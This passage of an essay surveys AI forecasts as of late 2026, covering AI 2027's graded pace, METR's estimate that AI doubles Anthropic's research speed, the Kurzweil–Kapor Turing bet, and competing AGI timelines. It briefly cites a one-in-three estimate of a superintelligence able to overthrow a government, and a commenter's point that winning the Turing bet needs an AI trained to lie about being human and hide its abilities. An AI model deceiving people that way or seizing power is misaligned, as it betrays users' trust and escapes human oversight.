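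Todd writes that most people expected three hours and that AI reached this in April. The panel's own report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), shows that the forecasts were off by slightly less than Todd's account suggests. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast but just below the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd's figure of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's.

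According to Victoria Bazir's summary of the panel's results, LEAP's experts also gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. AI did so in 2026.

The 2022 tournament supports Todd's conclusion that AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did, but newer forecasts of time horizons don't. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to first manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact more than experts had over the previous nine months, perhaps because they had more to correct.

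Medians also don't show how much panelists disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. If those forecasters are also right on other questions, the panel could give their forecasts more weight. One success isn't enough, because someone in any large group will have given a high number.

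### Forecasts that were too fast

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might develop until companies automate programming early in 2027 and build superintelligence by the end of that year. Because the scenario contains many figures, the AI Futures Project can estimate how fast events are moving compared with its timeline. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

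*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress through 2025 was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which may have raised the result. For one of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, AI 2027 had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%, but the best score was 74.5%.

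Two outside checks also found that AI was progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) argued this about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and one of the scenario's authors mostly agreed. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged progress to be only about a month behind schedule at the end of September. A one-month delay in the first six months means progress at about 83% of the predicted pace, so the two checks differ less than they seem to.

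The scenario's predictions erred in both directions, which an average pace can hide. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Todd reports, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. But the scenario also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and in August the authors saw no sign of this.

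Progress on time horizons ran at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the originally published curve. That curve contained an error, and progress ran at 104% of the pace predicted by a central path from the actual model.

The authors had described the course of events they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that those medians were too early. In 2025 their model's median date for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030, because he suspected that the model had flaws. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he still thought in August 2026 that 2030 looked more accurate.

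Company leaders missed some much shorter deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three claims about 2025 that did not come true:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code.
- Elon Musk of xAI expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of the year.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

A lenient grader might accept Altman's claim, since Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025. By September 2026 the site had settled five predictions and marked one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. We can't infer how accurate company leaders usually are from this 20% hit rate, because the site chooses "the loudest public predictions".

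Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic. He says it would have worked well to assume that anything they promised within six months would take between six and 18. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted roughly the advances in mathematics that came in 2026. Almost everybody else got this wrong, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

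### Why were most forecasts too slow?

Many forecasters weren't confident that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd recalls that this was still unclear in early 2025, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued to follow the new trend.

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons seem to repeat the same mistake. The best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. It would have to double about every seven months to reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December. Earlier in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. At those rates, the horizon would reach between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of December, close to Todd's forecast of six.

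Simple trends beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, which seems to favor extending trends, though forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. The people who expected AI revenue to triple in 2025 were extending a trend, but revenue grew faster than that.

Todd's second explanation is that he treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, a straight line adds two points a year and reaches 12% four years later. If the score instead doubles every year, it reaches 64% in the same time. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, growing roughly in proportion to their size while they are low, then slowing as they approach 100%. A forecaster who extends the small early rise in a straight line will therefore underestimate what comes next.

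The S-curve can also lead forecasters to overestimate progress. Some of the people who predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The score was already 72%, and it rose only to 81%. Epoch AI considered several possible causes, including faulty questions, and found none fully convincing.

A third mistake was to treat the known weaknesses of AI systems as lasting limits. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. De Neufville (2026) withdrew the objection in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, because the models were by then solving important open problems in mathematics. Todd had similarly expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea,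 and gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027.

Forecasts of AI's own forecasting ability show how quickly such a weakness can disappear. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) cited two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two.

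Nine months later, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on a standard set of questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2026, ten professionals still beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found this lead far too small to be statistically significant. Cowen was much closer than Silver on both measures.

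### Do benchmark results help to date human-level machines?

Good forecasts of benchmark scores are weak evidence about when human-level machines will arrive. In the survey for 2025, people who expected such machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's date.

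People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected it around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of Mechanize, who has argued that it will take several more decades. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track the abilities that matter. RE-Bench, for instance, contains tidy problems with quick feedback. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once, so an AI that matches human experts on RE-Bench can't necessarily take over their work.

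To convert time horizons into a date, a forecaster has to extend the trend to a length that would count as human-level, and nobody knows what that length is. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon an AI needs to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change brings the date forward by only about six months. But the AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps no horizon on these tests would be enough if the work also needs skills that the tests leave out, in which case extending the trend would not produce a date.

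The benchmark results count against some arguments for late dates. Anyone who expected human-level machines to take many decades because AI could not do original mathematics now needs a different reason. If scores had stalled after 2022, dates near 2030 would look much less likely than they do.

Revenue is a better sign of usefulness, since customers pay for work they value. It has grown faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, but the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 is still only about 0.1% of the world's economic output. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now.

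A more direct measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, because in AI 2027 that speed-up leads from automated programming to superintelligence. In August 2026 the scenario's writers graded this as one of the areas furthest behind schedule. After examining Anthropic's progress, METR estimated in November that the company was advancing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their own model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with the most optimistic author's settings.

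The reversal came mainly from better information about one company, and the new figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the low end, AI would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Zvi Mowshowitz thought many forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, since the AI companies had already described how fast they were moving. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also worried that some were now overreacting, because a small change in the assumed acceleration can move a predicted date a long way.

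## Where do the projections for 2030 stand at the end of 2026?

Computers now have much of the power that the early forecasters projected, but no machine has reached human-level intelligence. In December 2026 AI systems can do some intellectual work, including research mathematics, better than almost anyone, while robots still do housework poorly. Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom gave deadlines between 2029 and 2033, which could still prove right. Current forecasts for machines that can do professional intellectual work range from 2027 to about 2050. The forecasters disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up its own development.

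| Projected event | Forecaster and date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer as fast as a brain | Bostrom, 2004 to 2024 | Happened on time, even on his higher estimate |
| Brain-equivalent computer for $1,000 | Moravec, 2020s | Disputed: a graphics card reached the speed in January 2025, then its price rose |
| The same, with a higher estimate of the brain | Kurzweil, about 2020 or 2023 | Has not happened |
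| Machine that passes a Turing test | Kurzweil, 2029 | Disputed: happened in short tests, but not in the long one he bet on |
| Greater-than-human intelligence | Vinge, 2005 to 2030 | Has not happened, except at particular tasks |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, by 2033 | Has not happened |
| Machines equal to people in every skill | Moravec, about 2050 | Has not happened, and physical skills are furthest behind |

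### What machines can and can't do

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of a machine doing intellectual work at the highest human level, though a mathematician guided the approach. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code to 76,000.

No company is known to have reached the milestone that the AI Futures Project calls an Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A company could reach this milestone while its programmers were still contributing something that AI could not.

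Reliability limits how much work people can hand over to AI models. In May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of about three hours at METR's standard of 80% success. If the model was equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about eight minutes. If time horizons have kept doubling every four months, the 80% figure is now about ten hours and the 99% figure just under half an hour. Failures may instead cluster in particular kinds of task, in which case the models are more dependable on the rest.

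The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack the more basic ability to learn the way a person does, which makes them less productive. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI will help remove such limits.

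Physical work matters because Moravec's forecast was about robots. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that by next year AI would be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected this to happen about five years earlier. Moravec was right to put hand-eye coordination among the last skills that machines would master. He also put social interaction among them, but machines can already pass for people in short conversations.

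### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil has a formal bet on his 2029 date with Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and will go to a charity the winner chooses.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. In each trial, three judges exchange text messages with one computer and three people, without knowing which is which. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

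- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

This is much harder than Turing's five-minute test. The rules also bar judges and human candidates from using AI to enhance their intelligence.

Even a computer that imitated a human perfectly could fail. If the judges can't tell the candidates apart, and each judge ranks them at random and names the lowest as the machine, the computer has a 9/16 (56%) chance of passing a trial. A session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. With three trials, its chance of success is 92% if it must pass one, 59% if two and 18% if all three.

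A committee will have to settle this. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, each fill one seat and together choose a third member who holds a middle position. The committee can change the general rules only if these prove inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent. Kurzweil may call a session before 2029 if he pays for it, so he could have more than one attempt.

The bet is still open, and Kurzweil stood by his date in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. He did not accept the 2014 claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

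Two forecasting sites gave different odds in 2025 on questions about the Turing Test bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. Metaculus forecasters gave 85% on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), which asks whether an AI will pass the bet's test. Manifold traders gave 60% on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which resolves yes only if the foundation announces that Kurzweil has won. The sites also had different users, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

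Even a capable machine might not win the bet. A commenter on *AGI When?*, another Manifold market, argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. The computer has to claim to have lived a human life, keep this up for hours, and hide anything it does too quickly or too well, while AI companies generally train their models to be honest. Kapor could therefore win under the rules even if most people consider the machines more intelligent than themselves. The commenter thought one of the two men might concede instead.

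### What counts as human-level?

The usual term for human-level machine intelligence is now artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the main forecasts differ in how they define it. The table compares the definitions used by LEAP (the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel), Metaculus and the AI Futures Project.

| Definition | What the machine must do | Physical work | Other conditions |
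|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: AGI | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Must be on sale, and cost at most five times as much as a person to run |
| Metaculus: general AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems from job interviews | Yes: assemble a model car from instructions | A single system must do all of it |
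| AI Futures Project: Superhuman AI Researcher | Be worth more to an AI company, working without people, than the world's best human researchers working without AI | No | May stay inside the company |
| AI Futures Project: Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so be able to automate all white-collar work | No | May stay inside the company |

A machine could meet one definition and fail another. An AI without a robot body could do every office job and still fail Metaculus's test because it couldn't build the model car. A system that met Metaculus's conditions might still be unable to run a legal case or manage a factory. An AI company's best internal model could replace the company's researchers without counting as AGI under LEAP's definition, which requires a commercial product.

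The answer to LEAP's question also depends on opinion, because it is the year in which more than half of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists. They may take some time to agree even after a machine meets the definition. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main text.

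### The case for an early date

The most important new evidence is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic's version of an index of AI progress combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, because AI now does much of the research.

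*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a three-step argument for why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study.

Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If methods normally provide half of it and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

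Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that:

speed of improvement in methods = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same amount of compute, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

Finally, researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so they need still more help to keep up the faster pace for several months. Cotra's estimate comes to about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but both are rough, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

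If faster research produces better AI, which then makes research faster again, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether this happens depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the one before, improvements will come faster and faster only if AI more than doubles the speed of research each time.

Lifland and colleagues extended several trends to the point where AI could replace human researchers:

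- The recent growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do gives late 2027.
- Researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028.
- The AI Futures Project's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

At least three of these four results depend on data from Anthropic, so they support one another less than they seem to. If the company's progress is unusual, or if METR misread it, several of the dates will be wrong together.

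### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

The public data show a smaller change. When METR included models from every developer, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. The case for a lasting acceleration is stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

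Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR's conclusion deserves weight because its staff saw the data, but readers have to rely on the staff's judgement.

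Erdil accepts that AI progress is fast, but he doubts that the feedback loop will run for long. An AI company has a fixed amount of computing power at any moment and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. For AI to produce ten years of progress in six months, it would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use the same resources. Erdil sees too little evidence that it can, and gives such a speedup about a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI does all the research.

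The supply of computing power may also grow more slowly, since companies can't keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and the human workforce to slow, which would delay progress unless automation made up for it.

Physical processes set another limit. geohot, whose company makes a device about as complex as a phone, points out in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026) that a factory needs three months to make a chip and a ship from China takes three weeks. Suppliers send the wrong part, and components warp in the oven. More intelligence would help companies plan around such problems, but it wouldn't make the ship much faster. These delays are a good reason to expect robots and new factories to come later than automated office work, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will improve its own methods on chips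 that companies already have.

People might also choose to slow AI development down. ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower development even as his company sped up. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and their projected dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether those dates would have been right.

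### The present forecasts

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, without a deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, without a slowdown | One in three within a year |
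| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through a feedback loop | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |
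| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

Christiano, who heads the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, gave his estimate in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The forecasting group Sentinel had previously expected superhuman AI in 2031 (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

LEAP's median year of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Under the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and moves the date for an overall 50% chance to about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

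The AI Futures Project has quickly moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that by April 2026 he had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, he and his coauthors expected AI to replace researchers as well as programmers in 2027, a harder milestone with an earlier date than he had given the Automated Coder in April. These changes suggest that the forecasts respond to evidence, but also that a few months of disappointing results could make the dates later again.

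### Definitions or expectations?

The AI Futures Project expects these machines about twenty years earlier than LEAP's experts, even though it sets a higher standard. Its machine must beat top experts, not just professionals at the 90th percentile as in LEAP's definition. Neither definition requires physical work. Definitions therefore don't explain the gap, which would probably be wider if both used LEAP's standard.

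Some of LEAP's other conditions make its date later. A company must sell the machine within a price limit, and the panel must agree that it qualifies. The experts also had to allow for a deliberate slowdown. For example, someone might give a 50% chance of AGI by a certain year without a slowdown, but also see a 40% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that year. Their overall chance would then be 30%.

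The surveys also took place at different times. LEAP's experts answered in April and May, before METR's report and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sentinel moved its date up by about three years, but the same change would bring LEAP's median only to 2047. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from different expectations about AI progress.

LEAP's results suggest that experts disagree widely even when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that across all its questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

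Median dates can make a disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose either AI's feedback loop works and human-level machines arrive in 2028, or it fails and they are equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2050.

| Chance that the feedback loop works | Median date |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2037 |
| 40% | 2033 |
| 55% | 2028 |

Moving from 20% to 55% brings the median forward by nine years, although the forecaster's view of each possibility hasn't changed. The difference between Erdil and Kokotajlo is similar. According to Patel, they agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. Both thought the situation serious enough to need a plan now.

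Definitions matter more when they include physical work or, as in the AI Impacts surveys, the replacement of whole occupations. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could agree with him and expect a machine that can do AI research in 2027, while still expecting people to be repairing roofs and caring for patients in 2040.
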